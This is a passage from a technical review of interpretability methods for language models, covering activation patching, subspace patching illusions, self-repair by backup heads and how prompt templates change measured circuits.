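The results also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt and measures the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated causal tracing on 145 pairs of facts and compared adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. With noise, the effect of restoring feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16. With swaps, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swaps produced sharper peaks than noise.

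Results from the names task suggest why the methods disagree. The name movers normally give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the name movers attend to "John", so they still work normally. Adding noise to the second "John" instead split the weight, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the outputs of the four heads that guide the name movers then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after a swap. The noise apparently also disrupted other parts of the mechanism, so swaps are the better choice when a suitable second prompt exists.

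The choice of metric can change which position looks important. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of restoring feed-forward outputs at the last subject token with the effect at the subject's middle tokens. The table shows the ratio between them:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

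The last subject token is clearly more important when effects are measured by probability, as Meng and colleagues concluded. But when they are measured by logit difference, it is only slightly more important with swaps, and less important with noise.

Probability is a less reliable metric because it does not rise in proportion to the scores. Heimersheim and Nanda note that raising an answer's score by 2 can add 1 or 40 percentage points to its probability, depending on where it starts. Probability also cannot fall below zero. After a swap in the names task, the probability of "Mary" is only 0.03, so a head that works against the right answer can lower that probability by at most 3 percentage points. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two known heads of this kind when they used probability, but found both with the logit difference.

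The logit difference can also mislead, because the wrong answer usually has a high score in the corrupted run. A patch that only damages the model can lower that score and look like a partial recovery. Checking each answer's score separately reveals this.

A third choice is how many layers to patch at once. Meng and colleagues restored feed-forward outputs in several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda found that in windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The excess could come from layers that work together, as B and C do with the threshold reader, where denoising either one alone has no effect but denoising both restores the output. It could also arise because patching a window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers. In either case, the peak measures the effect of patching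 the whole window and can't be attributed to the layer at its centre.

### Patching one direction

Patching a whole vector replaces everything that differs between the two prompts, so it cannot change the country inferred at "Lisbon" without also changing the city. A narrower patch would replace only the part of the vector that represents the country. Many researchers think that models represent such features as directions, or as subspaces spanned by a few directions. For a direction v of length 1, the patched vector is

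h_patched = h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

where h is the original vector and h′ the vector from the other run. The patch takes the component along v from h′ and leaves the rest of h alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by training it so that the patch changes the output in the intended way.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed by using a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x through three hidden units. The units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0 in normal runs. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit.

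If x is 1 and we patch from a run where x is 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, although the third unit still holds 1. The difference along this direction comes from the disconnected unit, and the patch transfers part of it to the dormant one.

They then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction for whether the repeated name comes first or second, both in a feed-forward layer outside the known circuit and in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the average preference disappears, and above that it reverses.

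| Patched activation | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the feed-forward layer, patching along the learned direction had a large effect even though replacing the whole activation did not, and most of the effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider the residual stream safer for such experiments, because everything the model has computed so far at a position passes through it, whereas information can bypass a feed-forward layer.

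#### The dispute over illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard the effect as a fact about how networks represent information. They tested the three-unit network by removing the disconnected part, and found that even the third unit, which really carries the signal, fails this test. When x changed from 1 to 5, the output of the reduced patch was only 1.8.

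This result depends on the length of the remaining part of the direction. Wu and colleagues left it shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which makes the output 5, so the third unit passes. The misleading direction also passes, because with a single output both directions reduce to the same line, so the test cannot separate the two in this small network. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the network's hidden units would swap the roles of the faithful and misleading directions. Their argument relies mainly on GPT-2, where a similar rotation would have to mix a feed-forward layer with the residual stream.

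Wu and colleagues also doubt that the GPT-2 result matters, because the patch in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would call a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer and that three with this effect would be enough to change it. The low rate limits the practical risk, because an experimenter who required patches to change the answer would have rejected this direction.

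*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that patching the learned direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had validated, also had a larger effect than replacing the whole vector. Training a direction to maximise an effect can therefore overstate the effect even when the direction is meaningful. Looking for unusually large changes to the vector won't reveal the problem, because the patch never moves a vector further than replacing all of it would. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for subspaces that are statistically close to independent of each other, rather than training for an effect.

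We could use some pairs of cities to learn a direction for the country in the residual stream at "Lisbon", then test it on other cities and compare its effect with that of replacing the whole vector. Success on new cities would rule out a direction that fits only the training pairs, but would not by itself rule out that the patch acts through a dormant pathway.

### Activations outside the normal range

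Patches can create activations that never occur in normal runs, and dormant pathways are one example of this wider problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this can happen even when every number in the patch comes from a real run. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. All three kinds of intervention they tested in language models, including DAS, produced activations that differed from the normal ones.

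Such a difference is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network, but it undermines a claim about the model's normal mechanism if it activates parts that would otherwise be inactive. In one of their examples, a small network recognises class A with either of two hidden units, and a third unit stays inactive for all normal inputs. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to an input of class B. For one such input, the network then outputs A, as the experimenter expected, but only because the third unit has become active, and neither of the units that normally recognise A is involved.

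A patch can also look harmless in one context and change the output in another. Grant and colleagues extend the example with an extra number that represents the context. When this number is below 0.75, the patched network gives the expected answer, but between 0.75 and 1 it switches to a third class, which the unpatched network would not choose. This especially matters for tests of global availability, where an experimenter applies the same patch across many tasks. A changed answer on one task could come from the unusual activation rather than the content.

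Their remedy adds a second goal to DAS. Suppose a patch is meant to produce a vector with "Portugal" as the country and "childhood" as the period of life. The experimenter averages normal vectors that have both properties, and training then penalises the distance between the patched vector and this average:

L = ½‖ĥ − h_target‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_target)

Here ĥ is the patched vector and h_target is the average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched vectors closer to normal ones without reducing the intervention's accuracy. In a small artificial task, training on a version of this penalty alone reduced the distance between the two distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches remained more than 99% accurate. The learned directions also worked better on classes not used in training.

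The remedy requires knowing in advance which properties the vector should have, and the evidence that it improves generalisation comes only from artificial tasks. Grant and colleagues say that keeping patched activations closer to normal ones reduces the risk of using hidden pathways but does not remove it. They recommend reporting how far the patched activations depart from normal and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

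### Causal tracing and model editing

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME, a method that edits one feed-forward layer so that its activation for a subject produces a new answer. For instance, an edit could make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test, edited versions of GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Meng and colleagues also reported that edits worked best where tracing had found large effects, and took this as support for their account of how the model stores facts.

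Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) challenged this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They found that editing can also succeed in layers where tracing suggests the fact is not stored. They argue that a successful edit at the traced location does not show that this location is necessary for the edit or the best place to make it. It also does not show that editing works better where tracing finds a larger effect.

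Makelov and colleagues suggest that an edit like ROME's could work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer normally helps to recall the fact. They show mathematically that such an edit is closely related to patching a single direction, and the two had similar effects in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. In a separate experiment, they learned directions that made the model give a different landmark's location. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of those directions or replaced the whole feed-forward activation.

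Wu and colleagues object that each of these directions was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may do no more than produce one particular answer. This is a serious weakness of the experiment with learned directions, but does not affect the mathematical link between editing and patching.

The toy network shows how patching and editing can give different results that are both correct. Patching A has no effect because its value is 0 in both runs. But A has the largest attention weight, so it is the easiest place to write new information. In the corrupted run, setting A's value to 1.5 is enough to raise the standard reader's output from 0 to 1, while B would need a value of 4.5. Editing shows that the reader would respond to information at A, even though the network did not put any there, as patching shows.

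## Self-repair and redundant routes

A knockout can understate how much information an edge or a head carried for three reasons, each of which calls for a different test: the same attention head may read similar content from another position, the content may arrive through a relay, or later components may compensate for the loss.

### Redundancy within one attention step

In the toy network, masking B and C together lowers the output to 0, but masking B alone leaves it at 1. When only B is masked, the softmax moves some of its weight to C, so x falls only to 1.25. The output is capped at 1, so this drop doesn't change it.

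The softmax can also hide a position completely without any cap. If a head collects the sum o, masking position j changes that sum by

A_j / (1 − A_j) × (o − v_j)

Masking position j leaves the weighted sum unchanged whenever the value at j equals that sum, however large the weight on j. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* gives the example of three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, whose weighted sum is 1. Masking either of the first two positions gives the other the full weight, so the sum is still 1. Masking both gives the third position the full weight, so the sum falls to 0. Zeroing either of the first two weights after the softmax would reveal that position's contribution, because the sum would fall to 0.5. In the toy network, zeroing a weight after the softmax would not reveal the contribution, because of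 the cap.

The paper calls this effect attention self-repair and proves that gradients also fail to detect it. Let A_j be the attention weight on position j, g_j the slope of the output with respect to A_j, and ḡ the average of these slopes over all positions, weighted by attention. The slope with respect to the score that produces A_j is then A_j (g_j − ḡ). Raising one score increases the weight on its position and lowers all the others, so the gain and the loss cancel if the other positions are equally useful. Gradient methods therefore underestimate the importance of components that influence the head's queries and keys. Among the most influential attention weights in several language models, the researchers found such cases in every input, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

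Their correction, GIM, recomputes the softmax during the backward pass at a temperature of 2, which flattens the weights. Weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07, so the difference between the useful positions and the useless one counts for more. GIM also treats the normalisation factors as constants, and it halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input, because the gradient would otherwise count that input twice. For example, if an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15, the score is 180, but the input multiplied by its unhalved gradient is 360.

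On the MIB benchmark, circuits found with GIM averaged a score of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain attribution patching. This score measures how much of the model's performance a circuit keeps, and can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. On the benchmark's other measure, the distance from the full model's behaviour, GIM and EAP-IG did about equally well. When the researchers dropped one of GIM's corrections at a time in a related test on input tokens, dropping the softmax correction usually made the least difference. The benchmark results are therefore only weak evidence that attention self-repair distorts circuits much in practice.

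### Relayed routes

If an experimenter stops the last position of a text from attending to a source position in all 32 layers of a model, content can still travel between them indirectly. It can move from the source to an intermediate position in one layer and on to the last position in a later layer. With 10 intermediate positions and 496 ways to choose the two layers, there are 4,960 such routes, even if we count only one head per layer. Routes through two intermediate positions add 223,200, and routes of all lengths total about 4.3 billion.

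Most of these routes probably carry nothing that matters for the task, but no one can test them one at a time. It is easy to close them all by also stopping the 10 intermediate positions from attending to the source, but those positions need the source for their own processing. A word that follows "Lisbon" may be hard to interpret without it, so some of the damage would be unrelated to relaying the city to the end of the text.

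A better design compares four runs: all routes open, only the direct edges closed, only the relays closed, and both closed. If accuracy is 90% with everything open, 88% with either set of routes closed and 30% with both closed, then the direct edges and the relays are each nearly sufficient on their own. An experimenter who closed only one set would conclude that it hardly mattered.

Changing the content at its source avoids much of the problem, because every route then carries the changed content. But the change has to come before other positions copy the content. If a head copies the country from "Lisbon" in layer 10 and the experimenter patches that position in layer 15, some later positions will already hold the old country. The model may also have inferred the country separately at another position, such as the full stop, and the experimenter would then need to patch both. Content that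 a model has broadcast widely probably exists in many copies, so a test of global availability that examines only one edge would find little effect.

### Backup heads and copy suppression

Researchers first saw later components compensate for removed ones in the names task. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over much of the copying of "Mary".

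In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups contribute. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held those eight heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The total drop was then 0.85, about three times the drop when the backups could respond.

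Another part of the compensation comes from heads that do less than before. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of a word when earlier components predict it and it already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers may predict "love" again, and the head counteracts this. This mechanism accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

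In the names task, this head and a similar one in the next layer attend to "Mary" because the name movers predict it, and they lower its score. When the name movers are removed, these two heads suppress "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues found that they accounted for 39% of the total rise in later heads' direct contributions to the logit difference. Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so after the removal they attend to it more and raise its score.

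Thomas McGrath and colleagues found the same effect outside GPT-2 in 2023, when they removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model during factual recall, and named it the Hydra effect. They also found that late feed-forward layers partly erase what earlier layers have written, so removing an earlier layer leaves them less to erase.

### How much ordinary text shows

The names task uses very similar sentences, so compensation there might be unusually strong or regular. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how much the right token's score changed. They compared this with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to that score without passing through later components.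 If the direct effect falls by 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it rarely made up for the whole loss. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head, and sometimes the score rose above its original level. A fixed correction, such as doubling every knockout effect, would therefore be wrong for most individual cases. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited damage to circuit discovery, because the most important components usually still have clear effects after partial repair.

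Some of the repair comes from normalisation, which involves no component taking over. Removing a head usually shortens the vector in the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up everything that is left. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the removal, the change in the score is

Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

Suppose the score is 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, normalisation scales this up to 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard this as a rough indication.

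Feed-forward neurons also contribute to self-repair. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by taking away 0.7, removing the head removes both contributions and the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama 7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases tested. But the neurons involved differ between texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repairing one head on more than 16% of tokens, so an experimenter cannot switch off repair by freezing a fixed set of neurons.

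### Response to damage or normal operation

Training does not prepare a model for losing a head, so it is puzzling that models compensate at all. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components may each act to reduce whatever error remains in the current prediction. If one head has not copied a name, a later head could copy it instead. Induction heads seem to be an exception, since the researchers saw little sign that other components compensate for them.

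Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they moved their activations in steps from the value for one statement towards the value for its opposite, and measured the contributions of later components at each step. With λ = 1 for the normal value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite value, the contribution E of a later component followed a straight line:

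E(λ) = a + γλ

Here a is the component's contribution at the midpoint, and a negative γ means that the component opposes the neurons. Weakening the neurons' signal weakens this opposition in proportion. A component that stayed inactive until the signal was lost would give a flat line followed by a rise. Of 81 components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the contributions at intermediate steps well. In the names task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

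This evidence is strongest for the true-or-false task, where the researchers chose components whose weights linked them to words about truth. A smooth backup response could also look nearly linear over such a short range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. This is probably because changing a neuron to another value it naturally takes doesn't necessarily shorten the vector.

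The two explanations have different consequences for measuring flow. Suppose a head contributes 1, but knocking it out causes a drop of only 0.3. If a neuron always cancels the other 0.7, the drop correctly measures the head's net effect in normal operation and understates only how much the head delivers to the residual stream. If a backup instead starts contributing 0.7 after the knockout, the drop is a poor measure of the head's role in normal operation, because the head supplies the whole 1 in the intact network.

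### Larger models and other attention designs

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared self-repair in six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data. On the names task, they disabled enough of the heads that copy the right name to lower each model's logit difference by about 0.8. They then repeated the test with the responding backup heads held at their normal outputs, and again with the suppressing heads held as well. A negative loss in logit difference means the model favoured the right name more strongly than before.

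| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models made up for all of the loss, while the three larger ones made up for less than half. Much of the difference comes from copy suppression. In the 410M model, the suppressing heads normally reduce the right name's lead by about 25% of the logit difference, so they can compensate a lot by suppressing less when the copying heads are missing. In the 12B model, they reduce the lead by about 5%.

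Freezing the backup heads in the 12B model raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88, so larger models still have backups. But the response is spread over more heads, with 34 heads accounting for 90% of the positive response in the 12B model, compared with one in the 1B model. Gupta and colleagues suspect that other heads in the larger model change in the opposite direction and cancel part of the repair, but they have not tested this. On this task, a knockout understates the removed heads' contribution less in a larger model, although finding all the heads that respond would be harder.

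The design of the attention layers may matter as well. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values. For three tasks, Venkatesh removed heads one after another until performance had fallen by 80%. The table shows how many removals this took:

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
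|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuing repeated sequences | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates each ability in a few heads, which would leave fewer heads to act as backups. The comparison does not isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, because Qwen2.5 and Pythia also differ in their training data and prompts. Six or seven query heads share each set of keys and values in Qwen2.5, so one removal may do more damage there than in Pythia. In the two Qwen2.5 models in the table, the critical head for names and facts was in the first layer, where damage could disrupt almost all later processing. The controls removed heads in other layers, so they cannot rule this out.

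Models of the same size can differ in how many heads they use for the same ability. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that two heads are enough to account for continuing repeated sequences in OLMo 1B, whereas Pythia 1B uses six or more. An experimenter therefore cannot assume that one model has as much redundancy as another.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers who study causation have long known that removing a cause does not always remove its effect. In a standard example of overdetermination, two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal. The prisoner would have died without either one of the shots, so a test that removes one shot at a time finds no cause of death. In preemption, the second soldier holds fire but would have shot if the first had not. Only the first soldier killed the prisoner, but the prisoner would still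 have died without that shot. Aaron Mueller pointed out in 2024 that both cases cause trouble for interpretability methods that rely on such tests.

The toy network is a case of overdetermination, because B and C both supply content and either alone is enough. Backup heads are closer to preemption, but they are not a pure case, because the eight backups in GPT-2 small contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers.

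Knockouts alone cannot distinguish redundant routes from a backup that takes over when the main component is removed. In both cases, removing either component has no effect, but removing both does. The experimenter has to look at contributions in the normal run, where the redundant components B and C each contribute 1 and a pure backup contributes nothing. A contribution graph shows this difference, although it is poor at predicting the effects of removal.

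The difference matters for claims about a workspace. If two processes both receive the name "Mary" in a normal run, the model has shared it with both. A process that reads the name only after an experimenter disables the other one could access it all along, but no ordinary task disables a head. A count of the processes that can use some content should therefore include a backup only if it also uses that kind of content in normal runs. The backup name movers may meet this condition, because Rushing and Nanda observed them copying names on more general text.

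### Joint knockouts, frozen components and Shapley values

The most direct way to handle redundancy is to remove several components together. For two components, the interaction is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. With the toy network's standard reader, removing B or C alone has an effect of 0 and removing both has an effect of 1, so the interaction is 1. With the threshold reader, which needs both, removing either or both has an effect of 1, so the interaction is −1. A positive interaction therefore suggests redundancy, and a negative one suggests that the components depend on each other.

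The number of combinations to test grows quickly as more heads are removed together. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and the names task involves three name movers and eight backups. Removing many heads also moves the network further from any state it normally enters, which makes a large effect harder to interpret.

Gong and colleagues narrow the search by starting with a set of heads already known to matter. They measure the effect of removing each other head with and without the known set in place, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the set is missing. For the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 runs over the prompts. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure fell to 40%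 when they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, so the method was not just finding heads that matter in any damaged network.

The growth in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, including those among three or more heads, but it does not show which members of the set are responsible. The method also depends on a good starting set. Across twelve further tests that included other mechanisms, the method's ranking of heads had an average correlation of only 0.12 with the repair each head provided.

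Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a component's effect over every order in which an experimenter could remove the components. In the toy network with the standard reader, removing the first of B and C has no effect and removing the second has an effect of 1, so each gets 0.5 and A gets 0. This fixes the misleading zeros that single removals give. But B and C also get 0.5 each with the threshold reader, where the first removal has the full effect, so the average doesn't distinguish redundant components from ones that depend on each other. An exact calculation needs a result for every possible subset, which is more than a million for 20 components, so experimenters have to rely on samples for larger sets.

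To stop later components from responding to a head's removal, the experimenter can freeze the outputs of all later heads and feed-forward layers at their values from the normal run. This corrects for self-repair and gives the head's direct effect, but it worsens another problem by hiding relayed flow. If a head in layer 10 copies "Portugal" to an intermediate position and one in layer 20 copies it onwards, the frozen output of the layer 20 head still contains "Portugal" after the layer 10 head is removed.

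Freezing only the components that seem to provide repair is a compromise, but it can also mislead. In the 2.8B Pythia model, the loss with backups and suppressors frozen was 1.77, twice the 0.89 that the disabled heads had contributed directly. Either the disabled heads also mattered through later components, or holding the other components at their old outputs itself caused damage. Rushing and Nanda recommend more limited measures, such as freezing only the normalisation factors or using path patching. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, freezing normalisation made the backups easier to find, raising the success rate from 94% to 98%.

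### When removal overstates flow

Removing a component can also make it look more important than it is. Setting a head's output to zero is the harshest common method, and *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) warns that it can produce a more extreme response than replacing the output with its average or with the head's output on another text. Later components may perform badly simply because their inputs are unlike any in training, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

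Ahmad and colleagues illustrate how much removing an activation can change it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. Replacing the 5 with the 3 changes the activation by 2, the difference that carries the information. Setting the 5 to zero changes it by two and a half times as much. An average value is usually closer than zero to the midpoint of the two activations, but if they are almost the same, even a small shift can be many times larger than the difference between them. The experimenter may then attribute the damage to lost information when most of it comes from the size of the change.

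Components that depend on one another cause a different kind of overstatement. With the threshold reader, the effects of removing B and C separately add up to 2, but the whole output is only 1, so neither effect measures a share of the content.

A model may also need something that carries no information about the text, such as the start token whose removal did so much damage in Barbero and colleagues' small models. Replacing a head's output with its output on another text helps identify such cases. If zeroing the output ruins the answer but replacing it has little effect, the model probably needs a constant that the head supplies in both texts.

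## How the choice of task and prompt changes the measured flow

Most measurements of information flow come from a single task, and many use a single prompt template, a fixed sentence pattern in which the experimenter changes only a few words. The same model may move information differently on another task, or on the same task worded differently. A measured route therefore describes the model on the prompts tested, and further tests are needed to show how far the result extends.

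### Routes in classification and in entity binding

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J classify a text from labelled examples in the prompt. For film reviews, the prompt contained one positive and one negative review, each with its label, as in "Review: … Sentiment: Positive", and then a new review without a label. The other tasks were classifying questions, news topics and emotions.

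"Label Words are Anchors" scored attention edges by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Edges from an example's text to its label word scored highest in the lower layers, and edges from the label words to the last position scored highest in the upper layers. The paper then zeroed the label words' attention weights on the preceding text. This changed the predictions a lot in the first five layers but hardly at all in the last five. Doing the same to random other words had little effect.

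Another test replaced the examples with the stored vectors at the label words and at formatting words such as "Sentiment:". GPT-J chose the same label as with the full prompt 89% of the time, and its accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%. With random words in place of the label words, agreement fell to 49%. But the best of 20 random sets reached 71% agreement and 52.3% accuracy, so other positions also hold useful information about the examples.

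Entity binding is the task of keeping track of which items in a text belong together. For example, the model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and has to say what Tim loves. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, investigated what the last position uses to find the answer. They patched its residual stream with the vector from a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", which asks what Ann loves. The answer after the patch shows what the vector contained:

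- "Jam" means that it contained a position in the list, because Ann is in the second pair of the second prompt and jam is in the second pair of the first.
- "Ale" means that it contained the name Ann.
- "Pie" means that it contained a pointer to the answer itself.
- "Tea" means that the patch had no effect.

In Gemma 2 2B, this information was at the last position in layers 16 to 18. Earlier studies had used lists of two or three groups and concluded that models retrieve items by position. With 20 groups, position determined the answer near the start and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the name and the pointer mattered more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

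Classification and entity binding both resemble factual recall in that a late token in each group gathers information and the last position reads it. They differ in how the last position selects among those tokens. In classification, its attention weights on the label words in the upper layers predict the chosen label fairly well. In entity binding, it uses a position, a name or a pointer, and how much it relies on each depends on where the item is in the list.

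The two studies used different models and methods, so this comparison is rough. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made a controlled comparison in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, kept the top 5% of connections, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

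| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding are nearly useless on each other's task. The circuit found on mixed prompts does well on both tasks, but only because it combines the other two circuits, which together contain 98% of its connections. A circuit can therefore score well on a set of prompts even if the model processes those prompts in several different ways.

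### What a fixed template can hide

In all four of Wang and colleagues' templates, the label comes after the text it describes. If the label came first, the causal mask would stop information in that text from reaching it, and the information would have to take another route. The role of the label words may therefore depend partly on this order, which the experiments did not vary.

In studies of entity binding, short lists also made retrieval by position look like a general mechanism. It works well at the start and end of a list, so it covers every item in a list of two but only part of a long list.

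The names task has more variety, with 15 templates in the standard dataset and two orders for the names. But *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that researchers cannot average results by position across the two orders, because the important words are in different places. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead. GPT-2's circuits depended heavily on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's depended on smaller changes in wording.

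Across four languages, the models used many of the same components for the task, but the signals between components, meaning the directions in the residual stream that guide attention, were often specific to one language. The same heads can therefore respond to different information in different prompts.

### Tests on new prompts

Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found for one task variant also works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for instance with three people instead of two or with passive instead of active sentences, and found a circuit for each. They then tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs, neither did.

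The results varied by task. For continuing repeated sequences, all nine pairs carried over in both directions. For entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first item scored 0.93 on that item but 0.27 on the eighth. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that retrieval depends on an item's place in the list.

Researchers disagree about whether a model uses the same circuit for subject-verb agreement across different sentence templates. In this task, the model has to continue "The books on the table" with a plural verb. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that in GPT-2 small, two groups of templates had circuits with almost no connections in common. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. By contrast, *The Emergence and Sparsification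 of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that activations taken from one template controlled the verb in another about as well as activations from the same template, except that activations from the simplest template did not work in the others. The circuit also failed to apply when an adverb came before the verb.

These results may be compatible, because circuits with few connections in common can still do the same job. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that carried over in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that carried over in only one, and 0.45 for the few that failed in both.

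Some of the variation also comes from the search method. Wu and colleagues note that EAP-IG can return a different circuit when researchers draw new prompts from the same templates. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes a prompt from the names task for which EAP-IG found no good circuit, although circuits it found on paraphrases worked for the original prompt. So the model probably handled all the versions alike, and the search failed on the original.

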